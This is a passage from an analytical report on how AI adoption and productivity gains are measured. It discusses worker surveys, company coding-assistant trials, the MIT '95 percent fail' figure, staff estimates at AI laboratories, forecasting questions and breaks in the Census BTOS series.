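Gallup also links satisfaction with AI to managers. At organizations that use AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 7.4 times as likely to strongly agree that AI gives them more chances to do what they do best, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. Large ratios like these can come from small percentages. Overall, 14 percent strongly agreed that AI had transformed work and 36 percent that their manager supported its use, so the 8.7 ratio implies rates of about 32 percent among employees who strongly agreed they had a supportive manager and 4 percent among the rest. Some people also choose "strongly agree" more readily than others whatever the statement, which would inflate both ratios.

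### From a worker's task to a firm's output

Finishing a task faster doesn't always increase output. Chen and Stratton found that when programmers write code faster, slower reviews can hold back part of the gain. Imas considers such bottlenecks one of the main reasons that gains in experiments have been slow to appear in economic statistics. He also notes that people in experiments often receive training and a task that suits AI, while many employees get neither.

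The gap between workers' gains and the firm's is smallest where one person's task is close to what the firm delivers. Imas summarizes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised problems resolved per hour by about 15 percent. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent and the most skilled gained almost nothing. But even this company would sell more only if it attracted customers with quicker support or moved the agents to other work.

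Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI's effects. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2 percent. Pay doesn't measure output, and an employer can keep the whole gain, but the result is still hard to reconcile with large productivity gains that firms share with their workers.

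### Converting hours saved into a figure for the economy

The Real-Time Population Survey asks users of generative AI about time instead of productivity. Bick, Blandin and Deming turned the November 2024 answers into an estimate for the whole US economy, making an assumption at each step.

1. They asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. About 33 percent said an hour or less, 26 percent two hours, 20 percent three and 20 percent four or more. This step assumes that people can accurately imagine the week they would have had, although METR's first trial showed that programmers can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect.
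2. They divided the hours saved by the hours each person had worked. The average was 5.4 percent, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.
3. They counted everyone else as saving nothing, which gave 1.4 percent of all work hours. This assumes that AI costs nobody time, such as a colleague who has to correct a chatbot's report.
4. They gave more weight to hours saved by better-paid workers, who use AI more, and the figure rose to 1.9 percent. This assumes that pay reflects the value of an hour's work.
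5. They multiplied by 0.57, an estimate of labor's share of production costs in work exposed to AI. The result is a productivity gain of 1.1 percent, assuming that people spend all the time saved on more work and that firms' equipment stays the same.

The third step does not follow exactly from the second. About 22 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week, and 22 percent of 5.4 is 1.2, not 1.4. Longer working hours among users would account for a little of the difference.

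The fifth step depends most on behavior the survey did not measure. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) warns that workers whose employers don't know about the time saved may take it as leisure. They would be better off, but output would not rise. If they took half of the saved time as leisure, the estimated gain would fall from 1.1 to about 0.5 percent.

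Generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog. Comparing that with the original estimate of 1.4 percent would exaggerate growth, because the researchers later changed the order of their questions and revised the 2024 results. The current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), shows 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later, an increase of about a third. Applying the 2024 wage weights and labor share to the latest figure gives a productivity gain of about 1.7 percent.

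Nearly all the growth in time saved comes from having more users. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2 percent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. At about that time, it saved 1.6 percent of all workers' hours, or 5.7 percent of each user's hours on average. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent had used it, and the average saving per user was 5.6 percent. Much better models apparently did not increase the time a typical user reports saving. New users may have jobs less suited to AI than early adopters do, which would hide gains among the early adopters. People may also use better tools to do more or better work, which a question about "the same amount of work" would not measure.

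### Trials of coding assistants inside companies

Company trials can measure gains without asking people how much time they saved. The largest trial combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed third large company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues published the results in 2025, but the experiments began in 2022 and 2023. At Microsoft and Accenture, randomly selected developers got access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code. At the third company, everyone eventually got access, but the timing was random.

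| Outcome per developer | Effect of using Copilot | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed pull requests | +26% | +6 to +46% |
| Commits | +14% | −6 to +33% |
| Builds (attempts to compile the code) | +38% | +14 to +63% |

The effects in the table are for developers who used Copilot because they had access, not for everyone with access. Many people with access did not use it, so the researchers divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if 60 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other used Copilot, and the first group completed 13 percent more pull requests, the effect of use would be 13 / 0.5, or 26 percent. This method is valid as long as access alone changes nothing for people who do not use the tool. The division also widens the intervals, since it magnifies any chance difference between the groups.

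Imas adds that the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, perhaps because developers accepted suggestions and compiled them to see whether they worked. Developers could still have finished as much code as before, or more. If 75 of every 100 builds succeeded before, 138 builds at a 69.5 percent success rate would give 96 successes, 28 percent more.

In an internal Google trial, Paradis and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same realistic programming task and randomly chose who could use three AI features, including code completion. Engineers with AI took about 21 percent less time. The researchers caution that the confidence interval is wide, as one would expect when each engineer does a single task.

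Doing a task in 79 percent of the time means doing 27 percent more tasks per hour, almost exactly the increase in pull requests in the other trials. The match is largely luck, for three reasons:

- Programmers don't code all day. If coding takes up 30 percent of the week, a 21 percent saving on it frees only 6 percent of the week, enough for about 7 percent more work of every kind.
- A pull request has no fixed size. A developer who splits one large change into two smaller ones doubles the count without doing more, while one who uses AI to attempt larger changes may complete fewer.
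- Time on a task leaves out what happens later, such as a colleague's review or a repair the following month. A pull request at least has to pass review, but the count doesn't show how long that took.

The trials' results also differ on who gains most. Copilot helped junior developers more at Microsoft and the other two companies, but at Google the more experienced engineers benefited most. Google's task was complex and may have required more judgment about when to reject the AI's code, though one trial with 96 people is weak evidence for that.

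These results are still the best experimental estimates for ordinary company programmers, but they describe autocomplete tools from before 2025 that most of those programmers have stopped using. Newer trials are rare, and none in Imas's review, which covers research through March 2026, randomly withholds current coding agents from employees doing their normal jobs. The closest is an experiment that Shen and Tamkin published in January 2026, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The experiment is better evidence about learning than about output. METR's pilot of November 2026 used current models, but everyone in it had AI.

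### Do 95 percent of corporate AI projects fail?

In the summer of 2025, many news reports claimed that 95 percent of companies' generative AI projects had produced no return. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Conference attendees are not a random sample of executives, and companies choose which projects to announce.

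The 95 percent includes every organization except the 5 percent that had successfully put a custom or task-specific AI tool into use. About 60 percent had considered such a tool and 20 percent had reached a pilot, so the 95 percent includes about 40 percent that never considered one and another 40 percent that considered one but ran no pilot. Among organizations that ran a pilot, a quarter (5 in 20) succeeded. Their failure rate was therefore 75 percent, which is still high but lower than the 95 percent for all organizations.

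The definition of success was also strict. Users or executives had to notice a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for returns about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week might not qualify, and a project whose benefits nobody had measured would not, even if it had produced some. The figure excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40 percent of the organizations had deployed.

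The researchers describe their numbers as only directionally accurate, because the numbers come from interviews instead of company accounts. Even if the sample had been random, 3 successes in 52 organizations would give a success rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 16 percent.

Other surveys found much more success. In October 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported that about three-quarters of some 800 leaders at large US companies saw a positive return on generative AI. People Matters (2026) cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which 56 percent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI and 12 percent had seen both, so at most 44 percent had seen either benefit.

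Wharton asked leaders to judge the return, which can include time saved. PwC asked about revenue and costs, and Project NANDA required a marked effect from a particular kind of tool. The share of successes falls as the standard rises, from about 75 percent for Wharton to 44 percent for PwC and 5 percent for Project NANDA. Differences in who answered probably widen the range, because Wharton surveyed only people at large companies who were involved in decisions about AI. PwC's result is the most useful for judging how many firms have seen a financial benefit, but it still depends on chief executives' ability to distinguish AI's effect from that of other factors.

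### Staff estimates at AI laboratories

The largest claimed gains come from the companies that build AI. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported using Claude for about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50 percent, up from 20 percent. Anthropic asked about both dates in the same survey, so the earlier figures depend on people's memory.

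Anthropic compared the answers with other evidence, including 53 interviews and 200,000 records of work in Claude Code. Merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67 percent. Employees also said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This makes "productivity" hard to define, because if an engineer builds ten small tools that nobody would have paid for, output rises by much more than its value.

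Later surveys of more selective groups produced higher estimates. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code. The median reported gain was 100 percent and the mean was 220 percent, so a few very large answers raised the mean. In spring 2026, technical staff estimated, on average, that they were about four times as productive with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as with no AI. By then few of them had recently worked without AI, which made the comparison harder than it was in 2025.

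Anthropic cautioned that a fourfold gain in individual productivity does not make research progress four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose, for example, that progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, growing with the square root of each. Quadrupling the work without adding computing power would then double the rate of progress. If progress depended less on researchers' work, the effect would be smaller.

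METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, used the company's internal data, rather than employees' impressions of their speed, to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

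A doubling of progress is compatible with a fourfold gain for individuals, but does not confirm it. More staff or computing power can also speed up progress, and AI models improve most easily at well-specified tasks. METR's estimate is still better evidence than the staff surveys, because it comes from an outside organization and does not depend on employees imagining their work without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its figure.

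## How forecasts and policy have used these figures

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets settle each question using an agreed source. For questions about AI adoption, that source is usually a single published series, so participants are predicting the series, including its errors and revisions, rather than adoption itself.

### Forecasting questions tied to one series

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. One question is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. Forecasts will be checked against a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study that uses the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), or against a similar study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 18 percent for 2030, compared with 10 percent among the public.

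The experts were shown a baseline of 2 percent for autumn 2024, taken from an early version of the study. A later version implied 4.1 percent for that period. Murphy and colleagues disclose the difference and describe the experts' forecast of 18 percent as roughly four times the current level, but it was nine times the level the experts had seen. Nobody knows what they would have answered if they had seen the 4.1 percent baseline. An expert who estimated the future level directly would still say 18 percent. One who expected a rise of 16 points would say 20 percent, and one who expected a ninefold increase would say 37 percent.

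The revision also makes the forecast look less bold. Rising from 2 percent to 18 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 42 percent a year. The FRED Blog shows the share rising from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 28 percent a year. Reaching 18 percent from there would take only 26 percent a year. The revision affected shorter-range forecasts more. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market on the same question, the experts expected 4 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027. The 2025 forecast was double the 2 percent baseline they saw but implied no growth from the revised one. At its recent pace, the series will pass 8 percent around the middle of 2027.

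Another question, written for *The Economist*, depends on payment data. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* concerns adoption among US businesses in April 2026, as measured by Ramp's index. Forecasters gave a 31 percent chance to a result between 45 and 50 percent, and 25 percent to one between 50 and 55. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* then reported 50.6 percent, so a downward revision of 0.7 points would have changed the winning answer. Kharazian (2025), in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, explains that an update to Ramp's model shrank a half-point decline the company had published a month earlier. The question is settled by the figure "as first reported", which avoids a dispute over revisions.

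The forecasting question's title is more misleading than its rules, because it refers to US businesses rather than Ramp's customers. A Census Bureau survey estimated that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Anyone who relied on that survey would have chosen "less than 25 percent", which the crowd gave a 2 percent chance.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* is a companion question about OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the same index. OpenAI led by 24 points in April 2025, but Anthropic led by 2 a year later. Because Ramp's customers are keen on software, the index probably overstates both companies' adoption rates in the whole economy. The order would be wrong only if Ramp's customers favored Anthropic over OpenAI more than other businesses do.

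A vague measure is harder to fix. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) is about the share of leaders who will call their deployment "mature" in 2029, and three forecasters put it at 75 percent. Leaders may expect more of a mature deployment as the tools improve, so the percentage could fall while AI use rises.

### Low rates and slow diffusion

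The St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers took the low rates in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Researchers then asked why workers were so far ahead of their employers in adopting AI and what that meant for productivity. Much of that gap arose because the survey's question covered only the use of AI in producing goods and services.

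Even under the broader wording, Goldschlag, who also wrote the Economic Innovation Group's report on measurement, called diffusion "quite low" in many sectors. He compares AI with earlier technologies, including computers, which 24.6 percent of employed adults used at work in 1984 and 49.8 percent in 1997. Because those figures count workers, the comparable AI figure is the RPS rate, not the Census rate for firms. Computer use grew by about 2 points a year. By The FRED Blog's figures, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week grew more than three times as fast, rising 11 points in less than two years.

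The old wording also affected arguments about small businesses. *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites BTOS rates of 11 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 7 percent for those with one to four. Under the new wording, the spring 2026 rates were 37 percent for the largest firms and about 19 percent for those with fewer than 50 employees. The size classes differ slightly, but small firms were evidently further behind than the old figures suggested, which would have strengthened ITIF's case for helping them.

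A more serious mistake is to treat the change in the survey's wording as growth in AI use. Georgia CEO's *AI Adoption in US Business Is Growing* (2026) reports a consultancy's forecast, based on the BTOS, that 18.4 percent of businesses will use AI "to produce goods or services" in 2026, up from 11.2 percent in 2025. The quoted phrase matches the old survey question, which never produced a rate much above 10 percent, but the 18.4 percent figure matches results from the new one. Most of the forecast increase had probably already appeared in the survey in November 2025, when the Bureau changed the question.

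Allen, at the Federal Reserve, avoided this by calculating growth only up to September 2025, before the change. He also uses the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the Atlanta Fed's executive survey as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

### Joining a broken series

How should an analyst compare a BTOS reading of 5 percent from early 2024 with the 17 percent of November 2025? The last reading under the old wording was about 10 percent, so the change added 7 points, or multiplied the rate by 1.7. Either number can convert the earlier reading to the new basis:

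adding: 5 + 7 = 12

multiplying: 5 × 1.7 = 8.5

Adding 7 percentage points assumes that 7 percent of firms were already using AI only outside production in early 2024. Multiplying by 1.7 assumes that there have always been 0.7 times as many such firms as firms using AI in production.

| Treatment of the break | Early 2024 (%) | November 2025 (%) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 5 | 17 | 240% |
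| Multiply by 1.7 | 8.5 | 17 | 100% |
| Add 7 points | 12 | 17 | 42% |

Allen's industry figures can serve as a test, because industries had very different rates when the wording changed. Firms' plans to use AI within six months can also serve as a test, because the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives rates for those plans before and after the change.

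| | Old wording (%) | Adding 7 | Multiplying by 1.7 | New wording, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, current use | 4.7 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Professional services, current use | 22.6 | 29.6 | 38.4 | 33.2 |
| All firms, planned use | 14 | 21 | 23.8 | 21 |

Adding comes closer than multiplying in every row of the table. Multiplying is even less accurate when the ratio comes from elsewhere, as when the St. Louis Fed used European data to predict a US rate of 34 or 45 percent. But the table compares groups of firms at one moment and does not show how one group changed over time.

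The evidence conflicts on whether to add or multiply. In the year to September 2025, the old series rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent, or by 68 percent. Adding 7 points to both readings reduces that growth to 31 percent, the same as the growth in workers' use in the RPS over the year to November. Later BTOS readings fit multiplying better. If use doubled in the 21 months to November 2025, as multiplying implies, the same pace would have taken it from 17.3 percent to about 24.6 percent by early October 2026, which is the rate the Bureau reported. The slower growth implied by adding would have given about 21 percent. This doesn't prove that multiplying is right for the past, since growth may have accelerated. An analyst should give both 8.5 and 12 percent for early 2024 and draw no conclusion that depends on choosing between them.

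The Bureau could have measured the jump directly by giving each version of the question to a random half of the firms in one wave. With 10,000 responses to each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point. For charts, the simplest treatment is to leave the break visible, as Poleg does in *Firms using AI*.

A change in survey wording can also distort a test of forecasts. Goldschlag finds that firms' expectations anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which a little over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Shortly before the wording changed, only 14 percent had expected to use it. Comparing that figure with the 17 to 20 percent recorded the following spring would make firms look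 too cautious, because the earlier question was narrower.

### Wording a question that survives a change

Suppose a tournament had asked in mid-2025 whether the BTOS rate would exceed 15 percent by the end of the year. The answer would have been yes, although the rate under the wording that forecasters knew was about 10 percent. A safer version might read:

> What percentage of US businesses with employees will report using AI in any business function, in the first published national BTOS results for the two weeks that include June 1, 2028? Only results for the November 2025 wording of the survey question count. If the Census Bureau doesn't publish any for that period, this forecast question is void.

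Voiding a question wastes the forecasters' work. The organizers could instead convert the new figure to the old method of measurement, but they would have to decide in advance whether to add a fixed amount or multiply by a fixed ratio. They could also use the last figure from before the change, which favors people who predicted little growth.

The expert panel's rules also cover sources that change or are missing. If the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark changes, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to commission a test on the original version. If no suitable poll exists for a question about AI companionship, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself, with wording as close as possible to that of earlier polls. The rule for work hours is looser and allows a "similar study". Four surveys of US workers in late 2025 found overall rates of use from 21 to 46 percent, so the choice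 of a replacement could affect the result more than a year of growth would.

### Combining sources

The first step in combining sources is to match the quantities they measure. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much AI adds to output. AI users in the RPS save about 5.6 percent of their hours, and 39.2 percent of workers used generative AI in the previous week. Multiplying these by the 0.57 labor share used earlier gives a gain of about 1.3 percent. If the analyst instead treats the Census rate of 20 percent of firms as a share of workers, the result is 0.6 percent. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027, so the error equals about a third of a year's growth.

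One source can bound another when logic determines which must be higher, as with the worker surveys and the employment-weighted rates for firms. Ramp's index can't be used this way because it has errors in both directions, and no one has measured which is larger. Ramp accepts that its customers may be more likely to adopt AI, but argues that the index could still understate national use because it misses some tools. Ramp also argued that the old Census question was too vague and missed many users. Broadening the question raised the Census rate, which supported that criticism, but only by 7 points, compared with a gap of about 35 points between the two sources in July 2025.

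Changes within one series are usually more reliable than differences between series, because a constant bias affects every reading and largely cancels when readings are compared. Short-term changes can still mislead, so a year of data from either source is better evidence than a month. In July 2025, for example, Ramp's index rose by 2 points while the BTOS rate fell from 9.3 to 8.4 percent.

Even a long trend is unreliable if the wording, the respondents or the meaning of "AI" has changed. Changes in wording are the easiest to find, since agencies publish their forms. A change in what is counted is harder to notice. The Economic Innovation Group's chart of adoption, based on the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, counts firms using AI in 2019 but firms using or testing it in 2023. Readers can see changes in respondents only if the organizers publish who answered, as with the falling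 response to Stack Overflow's survey.

People's understanding of "AI" can change even if the survey form stays the same. A manager who thought of factory robots in 2019 may think of ChatGPT now, and may no longer count an old forecasting program as AI. A second series helps detect such shifts. When the BTOS rate jumped 7 points between waves, the RPS rate rose about 3 points in a whole quarter, a sign that something other than adoption had changed.

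### Proposals for official measurement

The Economic Innovation Group makes 11 recommendations for better US statistics. One is to add AI questions to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of more than 65,000 households that produces the unemployment rate. Software developers are about 1 percent of US workers, so a supplement that reached 50,000 workers would include around 500 of them. That would be enough to estimate the share who use AI to within about 4 percentage points and to check the opt-in surveys of programmers.

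The CPS would still be too small to study programmers in their early twenties. One person often answers for a whole household and may not know whether a spouse uses a chatbot at work. Extra questions also take up respondents' time in a survey whose main purpose is to measure employment.

Questions about AI use at home could also help measure benefits that national income leaves out, such as any gain to a family that uses a free chatbot instead of paying for a tutor. The Economic Innovation Group cites Makridis and Brynjolfsson's *Counting AI* (2026), which proposes changes to keep national income statistics from underestimating AI's effects.

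To measure AI use by firms, the Economic Innovation Group wants AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year and more frequent BTOS supplements. The annual survey reaches 300,000 to 850,000 businesses and lets researchers link AI use to many other facts about them. However, its results arrive late. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the AI results in autumn 2024. The BTOS is much faster but has fewer respondents, and the Bureau withholds about 28 percent of its state-level AI figures to protect confidentiality. Yearly questions would create a useful trend only if a core set kept the same wording, but definitions need updating as the technology changes. Asking old and new versions side by side for a year would resolve this conflict but make the form longer.

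The most ambitious proposal is to match AI companies' customer records to the government's register of businesses, as agencies already do with patent records. This would show which kinds of firms pay for AI and how much they use it, without relying on anyone's memory. It would also show which firms are missing from the customer lists.

This proposal would work well only if several providers took part. In Ramp's data for April 2026, 50.6 percent of businesses paid for AI but only 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, so an agreement with OpenAI alone would have missed more than a third of adopters. Free and personal accounts would be hard to match to an employer. Companies would also have to share commercially sensitive records, and agencies would need legal authority and strict privacy rules. The proposal has the most to offer for measuring how intensively firms use AI, but a few CPS questions would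 be cheaper and quicker to introduce.

### What agencies and Congress have done

| Measure | Status by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| BTOS | AI questions in every wave since September 2023; supplements in winter 2023–24 and 2025–26 |
| Annual Business Survey | AI or related questions in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, but not every year |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | a question on AI spending planned for the 2025 wave |
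| Federal Reserve household survey | questions similar to those in the RPS in 2025 |
| CPS | no AI questions |
| Matching of AI companies' records | a proposal |

In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin also lists the Census Bureau's survey of management practices among the surveys with AI content. The new spending data may take a while to appear. By mid-2026, the Bureau had published only the 2023 results of the Annual Integrated Economic Survey.

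Congress has mostly asked for more data. A bipartisan group of senators urged statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that businesses attribute to AI. The Economic Innovation Group supports adding questions about these to the monthly survey of job openings, but expects the answers to become less useful over time. Two bills and the administration's AI Action Plan propose creating an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate this work.

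The Census Bureau has also begun asking workers about AI outside the CPS. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* reports that about 55 percent of workers in the Bureau's household pulse survey in March 2026 had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those users, 24 percent had used it every day in the previous week and another 46 percent on at least one day. So 13 percent of all workers had used AI every day that week, and about 39 percent had used it at least once.

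The daily rate matches Gallup's for that quarter, and the weekly rate falls between the RPS readings of 35 percent in late 2025 and 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The total is 5 points above Gallup's, probably because a list of tasks reminds people of occasional use. Official sponsorship doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an earlier Census pulse survey overstated vaccination by 14 points. But this survey's agreement with Gallup and the RPS on regular use makes all three more credible.
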